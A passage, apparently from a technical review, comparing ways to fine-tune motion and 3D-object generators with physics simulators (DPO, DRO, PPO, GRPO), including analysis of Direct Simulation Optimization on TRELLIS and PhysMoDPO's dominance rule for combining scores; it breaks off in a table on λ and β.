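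Physics makes a useful gradient hard to obtain. When a foot is slightly above the floor, a small change in its height leaves the contact force at zero, so the gradient is zero even if the foot is about to touch the floor. Zhang and colleagues treat their controller as a black box because differentiating through it is difficult.

Robot Motion Diffusion Model, from Disney Research, avoids this problem by training a network to predict how well a non-differentiable control task would go for a given motion, then fine-tuning the generator through that network. The simulator is needed mainly to produce training data for the predictor. However, the generator may shift towards motions for which the predictor is wrong, so the results still need to be tested with the real controller.

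### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a number for each finished output. As in D3PO, each denoising step counts as a decision, and the update makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, which limits how far one batch can move the model. It usually also trains a second network to predict the expected score. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison between several samples for the same input. A sample with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

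$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If one of four samples passes a simulator test, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, there is nothing to learn from them, and DPO could not form a pair from them either. A graded score, such as the time until a fall, helps both methods.

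*ReinDiffuse* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2024) modifies the human motion model MDM to output a parameterised distribution, then trains it with PPO. The rewards are formulas that penalise faults such as floating and sliding, so training needs no simulator. Han and colleagues report a total error of about 1.5 millimetres on PhysDiff's three measures, compared with 4.1 for PhysDiff on the same base generator, and a lower Fréchet distance (0.385 against 0.433). This is a strong result for a model that needs no correction during generation. But the rewards and the test measure much the same faults, so the result mainly shows that training reduced the faults it penalised. Zhang and colleagues object that these formulas miss other problems, such as a badly placed centre of mass. *Re$^2$MoGen* (2026) still uses PPO with penalties for sliding, floating and ground penetration.

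Tencent tuned *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025), a billion-parameter text-to-motion model, first with DPO and then with reinforcement learning. Annotators compared 40,000 pairs of motions, and the team ran DPO on the 9,228 that had a distinct winner. It then applied Flow-GRPO, a form of GRPO for flow-matching models, with a reward for matching the text and penalties for foot sliding and drift of the body's root position. The team says it added this second stage because DPO is limited in enforcing strict physical and semantic boundaries.

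That reason is open to doubt. The annotators chose the winning motions by how well they followed the instruction and how plausible they looked, so the DPO stage never used a measurement of foot sliding. The problem may be the preference pairs rather than DPO. Human raters gave the finished model 3.43 out of 5 for motion quality, against 3.11 for the best of four earlier models, but no experiment separates the effects of the two training stages from each other or from the effect of more and cleaner data.

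Reinforcement learning can also train directly on whether a task succeeds. *DiPLO* (2026) applies PPO to a diffusion model that plans motions for walking and handling objects. Task success rose from 51.9 to 96.4 percent with a reward for staying close to a demonstrated motion at every step. A simpler reward for approaching the goal and surviving gave 92.9 percent. The difference between the two results is within the reported spread, so the demonstrations may not be needed during PPO training.

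Flow-matching models present an extra difficulty, because the probability ratio in PPO requires an expensive calculation along the whole generation path. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models*, replace the ratio in their method, Flow Policy Optimization. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the drop in flow-matching error on a stored sample since the model generated it. The substitute is

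$$\rho = \exp(\kappa z), \qquad z = \frac{\Delta\ell - \mu_\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta},$$

with $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ the mean and standard deviation over the batch and $\kappa$ a constant. Like Diffusion-DPO, the method assumes that a sample becomes more probable when its error falls. Because of the standardisation, $\rho$ shows which samples improved more than others in the batch, but not how far the model has moved overall.

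The researchers applied it to π0, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. In simulation, success at passing a cube between two robot arms rose from about 40 to 65 percent. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the trained model averaged 87.2 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for π0-FAST, a related model, and 79.2 percent for GRAPE, which uses DPO. GRAPE is a separately published model, so the eight-point gap reflects differences in both the base model and the training method.

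The method also depends on several parts working together. On one task, the success rate was 78.5 percent with the full method, 45.1 percent without clipping, and 32.4 percent when a standard reinforcement learning update replaced the new ratio.

None of these experiments compares DPO with reinforcement learning on the same generator and physical score. The D3PO experiment on images comes closer, but its scores were not physical. A fair physical comparison would use the same generator, training scorer and number of simulator runs for both methods, and would rate the results with a scorer that wasn't used in training.

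### Offline, iterated and online DPO

In offline DPO, the team collects all the pairs before training starts and can reuse them in any number of runs. The DPO stage of *HY-Motion 1.0* works this way. The pairs show the mistakes of the model that generated them, so they become less relevant as training changes what the model produces. Liu and colleagues say this mismatch leads to over-optimisation and reward exploitation, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

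Iterated DPO samples again from the improved model, simulates the new outputs, forms new pairs and trains again. Zhang and colleagues ran up to three rounds, and each one helped. Every round requires new generation and simulation, but the simulations within a round can run in parallel. The team also has to decide whether to replace the reference model after each round. If it does, the penalty applies only to drift from the latest reference, so the model can keep moving further from the original.

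Online DPO makes new preference pairs throughout training. VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* documents a training library that does this for image models. In its example, the model generates 16 images per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images become the pair. The run has 300 updates and fits on four GPUs.

Online DPO needs as much generation as GRPO, but much less computation for the update. With the 35 denoising steps of the VeRL-Omni example, generating 16 images takes 560 network calls under either method. DPO then trains on two calls, one for each image in the pair, plus two calls to the reference model. GRPO, in the form that *HY-Motion 1.0* uses, would train on every step of every sample, which is another 560 calls. But GRPO learns from all 16 scored images, while DPO trains on only the two it selects. Taking the best of 16 also favours images that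 the scorer overrates, so online DPO needs a reliable scorer.

### What the simulator costs

Suppose a team wants a 3D generator whose objects stay upright when someone puts them down. It could label 312,000 generated objects once, with one simulation each, and train with offline DPO, or it could run reinforcement learning for 8,000 steps with 48 new objects per step, which takes 384,000 simulations. Offline DPO needs 19 percent fewer simulations, and it has two larger advantages.

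The labels do not depend on each other, so the team can produce them in parallel. If a simulation takes 10 seconds and 1,000 can run at once, labelling takes 52 minutes. Reinforcement learning has to wait for the scores before each update. Even if all 48 simulations in a step run together, the waiting adds up to 22 hours. Overlapping simulation with training would shorten the wait, but the model would learn from slightly outdated samples.

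The team can also reuse the labels. Five training runs with different values of β need 312,000 simulations in total, whereas five reinforcement learning runs need 1.92 million. If the labelled set holds 24 objects for each of 13,000 inputs, and half of each input's objects stand, every input offers 12 × 12 = 144 possible pairs, although each object appears in 12 of them.

Both advantages shrink when the pairs have to be regenerated during training. Three full-size rounds of iterated DPO take 936,000 simulations, more than twice the 384,000 of one reinforcement learning run. Online DPO with 48 new objects per step takes as many simulations as reinforcement learning and has the same waiting time. Correction during generation takes few simulations at first, but with four per output, as in PhysDiff, it passes the 312,000 of a single DPO round after 78,000 outputs.

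When a score takes little compute, the compute needed to run a simulator hardly matters. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) fine-tunes a robot navigation policy by reinforcement learning, using a formula to rate 16 candidate paths at a time against a map built from the current depth image. The robot does not have to drive any of them.

No training method guarantees that every output will pass. If 5 percent of outputs still fail after training, an application that cannot tolerate that rate has to simulate each output before use. The table lists the resources needed for generation and excludes this final check.

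| Option | Must the score be differentiable? | When the simulator runs | Generation cost afterwards | Typical failure | Suits a team that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction during generation | No | Several times per output | 1.7 to 2.6 times as long in PhysDiff | Unnatural motion if corrections come too early or too often | needs few outputs or cannot retrain the model |
| Fine-tuning on outputs that pass | No | Once per candidate, before training | Unchanged | Little gain once most outputs pass; bias towards easy inputs | has a weak generator and wants a simple baseline |
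| Back-propagation through the score | Yes, or a learned substitute | To train and check the substitute | Unchanged | High scores on outputs that the score rates wrongly | has a smooth, trustworthy score and enough memory |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO, GRPO) | No | Throughout training | Unchanged | Instability; reward exploitation | has a cheap score, or needs the model to explore beyond its first samples |
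| Offline DPO | No | Once per candidate, before training | Unchanged | Pairs become outdated as the model changes | has a slow simulator and plans several training runs |
| Iterated DPO | No | In one large batch per round | Unchanged | Growing distance from the original model | has seen offline DPO stall and can afford new labels |
| Online DPO | No | Throughout training | Unchanged | Winners that the scorer overrates | has a fast, reliable scorer and wants cheaper updates than GRPO |

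## Using a pass-or-fail simulator test: 3D objects that must stand

An image-to-3D generator takes a picture of an object and returns a 3D model of it. If the object in the picture stands on its own, the model should stand too, because people put such models into simulated rooms for robots or 3D-print them. Generators often fail at this. Li and colleagues gave the generator TRELLIS pictures of stable objects from its training set, and about 30 percent of the resulting models fell over. Their method, Direct Simulation Optimization (DSO), tests the generator's outputs in a physics simulator and trains the generator on the results.

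### Adjusting one object at a time

Earlier methods adjusted the shape of each object by gradient descent. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Atlas3D*, do this while generating an object from text. An image diffusion model guides the first rough shape, and a refinement stage then adds physics. A differentiable simulator starts with the object upright on the ground and computes how it settles. If $R(T)$ is the rotation matrix for its final orientation and $I$ is the matrix for no rotation, the loss is

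$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{stand}} = \|R(T) - I\|^2.$$

An object can satisfy this loss without being stable. An upside-down triangle, balanced exactly on its tip, stays upright in a simulator because nothing disturbs it, but a real one would fall at the first touch. Chen and colleagues therefore add a loss that requires no simulation. They tilt the object slightly in 20 directions and compare the height of its centre of mass before and after. Tilting a stable object raises its centre of mass, so gravity returns it to its original position. With $H_0$ for the height before the tilt and $H_v$ for the height after a tilt in direction $v$, the loss that fits this description is

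$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{stable}} = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\max(H_0 - H_v,\, 0)\big].$$

(The printed formula swaps the two heights, which would penalise stable objects.) Another term flattens the surface near the ground, because most objects that stand robustly have flat bottoms.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Physically Compatible 3D Object Modeling from a Single Image*, start with a finished reconstruction and treat it as a solid that can bend and sag, made of a material the user specifies. Their method, PhysComp, searches for a rest shape that behaves as intended once gravity acts on it. The rest shape is the shape the object would have without gravity. The stability loss is the horizontal distance between the object's centre of mass and a target point at which it would not topple. The balance between internal forces and gravity is a hard constraint, so the optimiser cannot violate it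 to lower the loss.

Atlas3D and PhysComp both run a new optimisation for every object. According to Li and colleagues, Atlas3D takes two hours per object and PhysComp took 15 minutes on average on their hardware, while TRELLIS takes about 10 seconds with or without DSO.

### Labelling 312,000 objects

Li and colleagues selected 13,000 objects from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D models. They excluded originals that could not stand and kept only human shapes, animals and everyday items, because these often have two legs or tall, thin forms that are hard to balance. They rendered six images of each object and had TRELLIS generate four 3D models per image, which gave 312,000 models. They then placed each model upright on flat ground in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A model passed if its final tilt was below 20 degrees. The training loss never used the original objects' 3D shapes.

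Only 72,000 of the models, or 23 percent, passed. This is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent that stood in the test on training images, or with the 85 percent that the same generator reached on the evaluation set described below. The choice of difficult categories may explain part of the gap, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. The pass rate determines how many simulations a similar project would need to produce a given number of pairs.

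Each DPO preference pair consists of one model that passed and one that failed, both generated from the same image. An image whose four models all pass or all fail therefore gives no pair. If each model had an independent 23 percent chance of passing, about 65 percent of the images would give at least one pair. The real share is probably lower, since models generated from the same image tend to have the same faults.

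Li and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no property is better suited to DPO than to direct optimisation by gradient descent. Most small changes to an object don't affect whether it stands, so the label's gradient is zero almost everywhere. DPO avoids this problem because it uses the label only to choose the preferred object in each pair. Li and colleagues ruled out reinforcement learning because turning new samples into meshes and simulating them throughout training would take too much computation.

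This argument applies more to the label than to balance itself. Atlas3D measures balance by the height of the centre of mass and PhysComp by its horizontal position, and both measures are continuous and have useful gradients. The stronger case for pass-or-fail labels is that an ordinary simulator can produce them, and a simulation error affects one label instead of the gradient of the whole optimisation.

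### Direct reward optimisation

Li and colleagues also introduce direct reward optimisation (DRO), which trains on single labelled objects. Let $o$ be 1 for an object that passes and 0 for one that fails. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward of an object under the ideal generator equals β times the sum of a log-ratio and a normalising term. DRO begins by fitting the generator's version of this expression to the label:

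$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,o - \beta\big(h_\theta + \log Z\big)\Big|.$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the average log-ratio between the model and the reference over the denoising paths that lead to the object, and $Z$ depends only on the input image. DPO removes $Z$ by subtracting one object's reward from another's, which is impossible with a single object.

DRO removes it by changing the labels. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary. With a suitable β, any label $l$ for a fail and any larger label $u$ for a pass would lead to the same ideal generator. Suppose that $l$ is so low and $u$ so high that $\beta(h_\theta + \log Z)$ stays between them throughout training. The absolute difference is then $u - \beta(h_\theta + \log Z)$ for a pass and $\beta(h_\theta + \log Z) - l$ for a fail. Since $u$, $l$ and $\log Z$ do not depend on the parameters being trained, they do not affect the gradient. Training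 only has to raise $h_\theta$ for passes and lower it for fails.

Replacing the log-ratio with denoising errors, by the same approximation as in Diffusion-DPO, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = T\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(t)\, s\, e_\theta\big], \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the object passed,}\\ -1 & \text{if it failed.}\end{cases}$$

This applies the ordinary diffusion loss to objects that pass and the same loss with its sign reversed to objects that fail. It can use every labelled object, including those from images where all four objects failed. β drops out, and so does the reference model's error, because it is a constant. Training therefore never has to run the reference model.

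Nothing in DRO's loss keeps the model close to the reference. The error on a passing object cannot fall below zero, but the error on a failed object can grow indefinitely, so the loss has no lower bound. Suppose a passing and a failed object both start with an error of 0.100. Lowering the first to 0.098 and raising the second to 0.104 gives a combined loss of −0.006, leaving out the constant factors. Errors of 0.5 and 0.6 give a much lower loss of −0.1, even though the model can then hardly denoise either object. Diffusion-DPO's gradient weakens as the gap between the two errors widens, but DRO's does not. The absolute value would have reversed the gradient for a failed object once its reward fell below $l$. Because the loss omits it, the team has to stop training before the model deteriorates.

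The low pass rate may make this worse. Li and colleagues say they picked the 3D models for each image uniformly at random, so about three quarters of the training examples would be fails. On balance, the loss would then worsen denoising for any feature that passing and failing objects share.

Li and colleagues' results at different training lengths fit this concern. They measured geometry by Chamfer distance, the average distance from points on each surface, generated and true, to the nearest points on the other. Between 3,000 and 4,000 steps of DRO, the share of stable objects rose from 96.9 to 99.0 percent and the Chamfer distance improved from 0.0464 to 0.0440. At 5,000 steps, stability was almost unchanged at 98.7 percent, but the Chamfer distance had nearly doubled to 0.0853. The main DRO result comes from the 4,000-step model. The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing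 that point, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

### Stability and geometry after training

TRELLIS has two flow-matching networks, one for the coarse shape and one for fine detail. Li and colleagues trained only the first, because coarse shape largely determines whether an object stands. They updated it through LoRA, a small set of added weights. They ran DPO for 8,000 steps with β = 500, a value they took from earlier work on video generation without much tuning. As a baseline, they gave TRELLIS 8,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the 72,000 passing objects.

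For evaluation, they used the 100 plants, animals and characters that Guo and colleagues had collected from Objaverse. They removed the 35 whose true shape falls over and rendered 12 images of each of the remaining 65, giving 780 test images. None of these objects were in the DSO training data. The table also shows results in Isaac Gym, a second simulator used as a held-out scorer, meaning that it was not used to label the training data. The F-score combines the share of generated points close to the true surface with the share of true points close to the generated surface.

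| Model | Stable in MuJoCo | Average tilt | Stable in Isaac Gym | Chamfer distance (lower is better) | F-score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | 85.1% | 14.14° | 97.3% | 0.0485 | 73.12 |
| TRELLIS + SFT | 89.5% | 10.22° | not reported | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| TRELLIS + DPO | 95.1% | 5.42° | 99.3% | 0.0480 | 73.62 |
| TRELLIS + DRO | 99.0% | 1.88° | 99.6% | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| Atlas3D | 69.4% | 32.86° | 88.7% | not reported | not reported |

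In MuJoCo, the original TRELLIS failed on about 116 of the 780 images, SFT on 82, DPO on 38 and DRO on 8. DPO's advantage over SFT supports using failed objects in training. But the 780 results are far from independent. Eleven of the 65 objects account for about 60 of the original model's 116 failures, so the comparison depends heavily on a few difficult shapes.

The results depend heavily on the simulator. In Isaac Gym the original TRELLIS failed on only about 21 images, so most of its failures in MuJoCo did not recur there. The two DSO models still do better than it, which suggests they learned more than a peculiarity of MuJoCo, but the gain from DRO shrinks from 13.9 percentage points in MuJoCo to 2.3 in Isaac Gym. Li and colleagues do not explain why the results differ so much between simulators. They show 3D prints that stand but report no success rate for them, so it is unclear which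 gain is closer to what tests on real objects would find.

The version published at ICCV 2025 reports the same geometry results for SFT and DRO, with a Chamfer distance of 0.0440 and an F-score of 76.17. Two models with different losses and training lengths are unlikely to match to the last digit on both measures. The DRO figures fit the other DRO runs in the paper, so the mistake is probably in the SFT row. In a separate test on alarm clocks, the average tilts of 14.14 and 5.58 degrees also repeat figures that belong to other objects, which makes copying errors more likely. Until someone corrects or reproduces the table, we can't use it to tell whether SFT preserves geometry better than DPO. This problem does not affect the stability figures, which differ between SFT and DRO.

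The comparison with Atlas3D does not isolate the effect of training versus optimisation, because Atlas3D builds on an older kind of generator and works from text, so Li and colleagues gave it captions of the test images. PhysComp offers a closer comparison because it started with TRELLIS outputs. Li and colleagues ran it on images of the 11 difficult objects, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. It returned an object in only 46.2 percent of runs, which they attribute to numerical problems, though the time limit may also have contributed. Of the returned objects, 80.3 percent stood, so 37 percent of all runs ended with a standing object. On the same images, the standing rate was 54.5 percent for the original TRELLIS, 82.6 percent for DPO and 95.5 percent for DRO. PhysComp also raised the Chamfer distance from 0.0529 to 0.0698.

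### What the 20-degree cut-off discards

An object that tilts by 19 degrees passes, but one that tilts by 21 degrees fails. Each pair consists of one passing and one failing object, so no pair compares an object leaning at 25 degrees with one lying flat, or an object tilting by 1 degree with one tilting by 15. The tilt angle itself might therefore seem to be a better score.

The published averages suggest that the exact tilt angle would add little to the pass-or-fail result. Across the four TRELLIS models in the table, the average tilt rises almost exactly in a straight line with the failure rate. The line implies an average tilt of about 1 degree for objects that pass and about 89 degrees for objects that fail. Nearly all objects apparently either stay upright or fall right over, so a cut-off at 10 or 40 degrees would probably have produced almost the same labels.

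More importantly, the pass-or-fail label omits the margin by which an object stands or falls. A figurine whose centre of mass lies a millimetre outside its feet ends up as flat on the ground as one with no feet, so neither the label nor the final tilt distinguishes them. A broad vase and a figure balanced on one toe also get the same label if both stand. The distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the area of support would show the difference, as would the largest push an object can withstand.

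Li and colleagues tested robustness by giving objects a random initial tilt of up to 0.08, presumably in radians (4.6 degrees). Stability fell by 7.9 percentage points for the original TRELLIS, 7.1 for DPO and 5.3 for DRO. The DPO model lost almost as many objects to a small tilt as the original did, as one would expect if the training labels did not record by what margin each object passed. A team that needs robust objects could add such disturbances to the labelling simulation and pass only the objects that survive most of them.

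### Training with less data or without real objects

Li and colleagues trained six DPO models with the same settings on progressively less data. One sixteenth of the full set, about 19,000 labelled objects, gave results comparable to the main run, so a team could skip about 94 percent of the simulations. The model collapsed on extremely small sets, the smallest of which was one sixty-fourth of the full set. The results suggest that preference training mostly shifts the generator towards stable shapes that it can already produce. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits DSO, because a generator that almost never produces a stable object provides almost no preferred examples for training.

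They also replaced the rendered images with synthetic ones. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 object descriptions, the image generator FLUX turned them into pictures, and TRELLIS generated 64,000 objects from the pictures. After training on this set, DPO reached 93.5 percent stability and DRO 97.6 percent, about 1.5 percentage points below the main runs. Chamfer distance, the geometry measure, was also close to the main runs, at 0.0483 for DPO and 0.0455 for DRO. A team can therefore train this way without a collection of 3D objects, although it still needs one to measure geometry.

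### The flat base

When Li and colleagues continued DPO training for too long, stability kept improving but geometry got much worse. The model began to put a flat structure under its objects, like the stand of a trophy, which kept them from toppling. This is reward exploitation, but it does not rely on a simulator error, since an object on a wide base does stand. The label did not measure whether the object still matched the picture, and the penalty for departing from the reference model was too weak to prevent the change.

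Giving objects a flat bottom is an effective way to make them stand, and it requires no training. As a baseline, Li and colleagues sliced TRELLIS's objects flat just above their lowest point. With the cut at a height of 0.05, 94.2 percent of the objects stood, close to DPO's 95.1 percent. The Chamfer distance was 0.0502, compared with 0.0480 for DPO and 0.0485 for the untouched objects. Higher cuts damaged the geometry more without reliably improving stability. DRO did clearly better on both measures, but DPO's advantage over a single slice is small, and much of it is that DPO keeps the feet intact.

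Chamfer distance and F-score would be noticeably worse if large bases were common. Li and colleagues scale each object to fit a cube with sides of length 1 and align it with the true shape before measuring. Suppose a wide plate makes up 20 percent of the generated surface and its points lie 0.15 from the true object on average. The average distance from generated to true points then rises by 0.03, which is large compared with a typical Chamfer distance of about 0.05. But if only one object in 20 has such a plate, the average over the test set rises by 0.0015, and nobody could tell from the number alone that a base caused the increase.

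Smaller bases are harder to detect. The F-score counts a point as correct if it lies within 0.05 of the other surface. For a figurine 20 centimetres tall that fills the cube, this distance is 1 centimetre, so a thin pad around the feet, thicker ankles or longer feet could leave the F-score unchanged. The DPO model's Chamfer distance is slightly better than the original's, so widespread large plates are unlikely at 8,000 steps, but these smaller changes are still possible.

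Li and colleagues also generated 800 objects with the original TRELLIS and found no significant correlation between Chamfer distance and tilt. They conclude that better stability need not come at the expense of geometry. That is reasonable for the original model's objects, but we can't infer from it what happens when training continues to optimise for stability, which is when the flat base appeared.

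Both geometry measures also require the true 3D shape, which is missing for ordinary photographs. In a test on 30 photographs each of alarm clocks and motorcycles on kickstands, DSO raised stability from 67.5 to 85.0 percent for the clocks and from 44.4 to 58.1 percent for the motorcycles. This test measured only stability and tilt, so a motorcycle generated with a slab under it would have counted as a success. A more direct check is to generate each object before and after training from the same image and starting noise, compare its area near the ground, and inspect the objects whose area grew most.

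## Combining physical scores with faithfulness to the request: humanoid motion

One pass-or-fail test can check whether an object stands, but it did not stop TRELLIS from putting flat bases under its objects. A humanoid motion has to meet several requirements: a tracking controller must be able to follow it, the feet should not slide, the movement must show the action in the text, and some requests specify where a hand or foot must go. Improving one of these can make another worse. PhysMoDPO (Zhang et al., March 2026) uses all four to choose preference pairs, whereas earlier preference training for motion used only text match.

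### Earlier work: text match as the only score

*MoDiPO* (Pappa, Collorone et al., 2024) applied Diffusion-DPO to two text-to-motion models, MDM and MLD. Each model generated several motions per text, and one of two learned rankers ordered the motions by how well they matched the text. The first ranker was TMR, a retrieval model that places texts and motions in a shared space, with each text close to the motions it describes. The second was a pair of encoders originally designed to evaluate motion generators.

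With TMR as the ranker, training lowered MLD's Fréchet distance to real motions (FID) from 0.459 to 0.303. The text match, the property TMR scored, hardly changed. An evaluator placed a motion's own text among its three best matches in 75.5 percent of cases before training and 75.8 percent after. The training may have helped mainly by removing bad samples. Pappa and colleagues generated eight motions per text and kept only the lowest-ranked one. With the evaluation encoders as the ranker, training lowered the FID of these motions from 0.997 to 0.789.

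Their tests of pair selection are also useful for work on physical feasibility. Drawing the winner from the upper half of the ranking and the loser from the lower half gave a Fréchet distance of 0.303, compared with 0.325 for pairing the best motion with the worst. Adding MDM's motions to the pairs for MLD raised the distance to 0.345, so MLD learned more from its own samples.

*SoPo* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes the winners from recorded motions and the losers from the model in training. At each step the model generates two or four motions for a text, and the one with the lowest TMR score becomes the loser if that score is below 0.45. Otherwise the step uses only the recorded winner. The threshold keeps a good motion from becoming a loser just because the other samples were better. On an improved version of MLD, this method lowered the Fréchet distance from 0.450 to 0.174, while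 online DPO lowered it to 0.410 and offline DPO worsened it slightly to 0.470.

A weakness of this design is that every winner is a recording and every loser is generated. The loss therefore favours any difference between the two groups, whether or not it affects how the motion looks or how well a robot can perform it. A recording also shows only that a human could perform the motion. Neither MoDiPO nor SoPo tested whether a controller could execute the generated motions.

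### One round of PhysMoDPO

Zhang and colleagues started from two existing generators. One is the model from *MotionStreamer* (2025), which generates a motion from text piece by piece and can respond to new instructions as they arrive. The other comes from *OmniControl* (2023) and also accepts target positions for chosen joints, such as the pelvis or a wrist. A round of training has five steps:

1. The generator produces several motions for the same input (12 per text with MotionStreamer).
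2. A tracking controller, DeepMimic, makes a simulated human body imitate each motion. Its weights never change.
3. The scorers rate the executed motions.
4. A selection rule picks a winner and a loser.
5. The generator trains on the original versions of these two motions, from before the simulation.

The next round repeats this with the improved generator.

Here $X$ is the generated motion and $X'$ is the motion the simulated body performed. The scorers rate $X'$ because that is what a robot would do. If a handstand ends in a fall, the text score should reflect the fall. The training uses $X$ because DPO is designed for samples from the model itself. Training on $X'$ would teach the generator to copy the controller's movements, including its mistakes.

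The loss adds a supervised term on the winner to the Diffusion-DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(X_{\mathrm{win}}, X_{\mathrm{lose}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(X_{\mathrm{win}}).$$

Zhang and colleagues trained OmniControl for 4,000 steps in batches of 64 pairs, with λ = 2 and β = 20. They trained MotionStreamer for 5,000 steps with λ = 1 and β = 5, updating only the diffusion part of the network. They removed all requests that need an object to support the body, such as climbing stairs, because their simulation contains only a flat floor.

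### The four scores

All four scores are higher for better motions. The first is the negative of the tracking distortion, which measures how much the controller changed the motion:

$$R_{\mathrm{track}} = -\|X' - X\|^2.$$

A motion that the body can follow exactly scores zero, and a fall gives a large negative score. On its own, this score favours cautious motion and, in the extreme, standing still, as in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

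The second score counts the frames in which a foot slides:

$$R_{\mathrm{slide}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[h_i < h_0]\;\mathbf{1}[v_i > v_0].$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $h_i$ is the height of the foot in frame $i$, $v_i$ is its horizontal speed, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The limits are $h_0$ = 5 centimetres and $v_0$ = 0.5 metres per second. Tracking distortion is a poor substitute for this score because a slipping foot is a small part of the whole body, and because the distortion is zero if the generated motion already contains the slide and the controller reproduces it. The score misses slides slower than $v_0$, so a foot that slides at 0.4 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in a second without being counted.

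The third score is the cosine similarity between the text and the executed motion in TMR's shared space:

$$R_{\mathrm{text}} = \cos\big(\mathrm{TMR}(c_{\mathrm{text}}),\, \mathrm{TMR}(X')\big).$$

Without it, a stable walk could beat an unstable jump when the text asks for a jump.

The fourth score applies only when the input includes target positions $c_{\mathrm{path}}$:

$$R_{\mathrm{path}} = -\frac{\|W \odot (X' - c_{\mathrm{path}})\|^2}{\|W\|_1}.$$

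The mask $W$ is 1 for the joints and frames that have a target and 0 elsewhere, so the score is the negative of the average squared distance from the targets. Without this score, a realistic waving motion could be preferred even if the hand was in the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues added the scores one at a time and ran a single round of training for each combination. Text distance is the distance between a motion and its text, as measured by an evaluation model.

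| Scores used to choose pairs | Path error | Text distance | FID | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniControl before training | 0.1998 | 4.23 | 5.82 | 115.1 |
| Tracking | 0.1467 | 3.43 | 1.61 | 74.8 |
| Tracking, path | 0.1447 | 3.41 | 1.45 | 74.5 |
| Tracking, path, sliding | 0.1422 | 3.40 | 1.21 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, path, sliding, text | 0.1421 | 3.36 | 1.17 | 72.1 |

Most of the improvement came with the tracking score. The other three scores together lowered the path error by a further 3 percent and the Fréchet distance by 27 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that training on tracking alone favoured overly conservative motions and diverged sooner, but after one round the tracking-only model was still far better than the untrained one. The supervised term may have prevented the collapse to standing still, or the collapse may take more than one round to appear.

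Adding the text score raised jerk from 68.4 to 72.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more dynamic movement, as one would expect if the text score counteracts caution. However, the order in which they added the scores matters, because the sliding score might have shown a smaller effect if added after the text score. The table also has no version without tracking. The paper does not report the spread over repeated runs, so a difference such as 0.1422 against 0.1421 is too small to interpret.

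### The dominance rule

A common way to combine several scores is to normalise them and add them with weights. Suppose that motion A hardly moves and scores +2.0 for tracking, +1.0 for sliding and −1.5 for text, while motion B walks as requested and scores −0.5, 0 and +1.0 on the same three measures. With equal weights the totals are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so training favours the motion that hardly moves. B gets the higher total only if the text score has more than 1.4 times the weight of each of the other scores, and nobody knows the right weight in advance.

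The dominance rule accepts a pair only if the winner beats the loser on every score, so A and B form no pair. The rule uses only the order of the motions on each score, so it needs no weights or normalisation. An error in one scorer can remove a valid pair, but the winner of any accepted pair still beats the loser on all the other scores.

With one round of training and all four scores, the dominance rule gave a path error of 0.1421 and a Fréchet distance of 1.17. The weighted sum gave 0.1476 and 1.61, which is no better than using the tracking score alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the sum was sensitive to its weights and encouraged reward exploitation, but they publish results for only one version and do not list its weights. A better-tuned sum might have narrowed the gap.

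The price of the rule is the number of pairs it rejects. Twelve motions form 66 pairs. If the scores were independent, one of the two motions in a pair would win on all $m$ scores with probability $2^{1-m}$:

$$66 \times 2^{1-3} = 16.5, \qquad 66 \times 2^{1-4} = 8.25.$$

About 16 pairs would therefore qualify with three scores and 8 with four. A team that generates only four motions per input has six pairs. With four scores, an average of 0.75 pairs per input would qualify, so many inputs would provide nothing to train on.

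Fewer pairs qualify when the scores conflict. If tracking and text match are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5 and sliding is independent of both, 11 of the 66 pairs qualify, compared with 16 if all three scores are independent. With a correlation of +0.5, 22 pairs qualify. The worst case is an input for which no trackable motion matches the text, because no pair then qualifies and the model gets no training on the kind of input where it most needs it.

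Ties cause a similar loss, because the published rule requires the winner to be strictly better on every score. If neither motion contains a sliding frame, both have a sliding score of zero and the pair fails, however much they differ on the other scores. This should happen more often as the generator improves. A rule that accepts equal scores, as long as the winner is better on at least one, would keep these pairs.

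Discarding pairs seems to do little harm. With an apparently random fifth of the preference data, the path error was 0.1434 and the Fréchet distance 1.34, both still better than with the weighted sum. The quality of the pairs mattered more than their number, as in DSO, where a sixteenth of the data was enough.

### The supervised term and β

Without the supervised term, preference training made OmniControl worse at following its targets. The path error rose 18 percent, from 0.1998 to 0.2348, while the Fréchet distance fell only from 5.82 to 5.28. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser.

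Zhang and colleagues varied λ and β separately. The table sorts their results by the ratio λ/β, which sets the size of the supervised gradient relative to the preference gradient at the start of training.

| λ | β | λ/β | Path error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no preference loss | – | 0.1536 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1513 | 2.42 |
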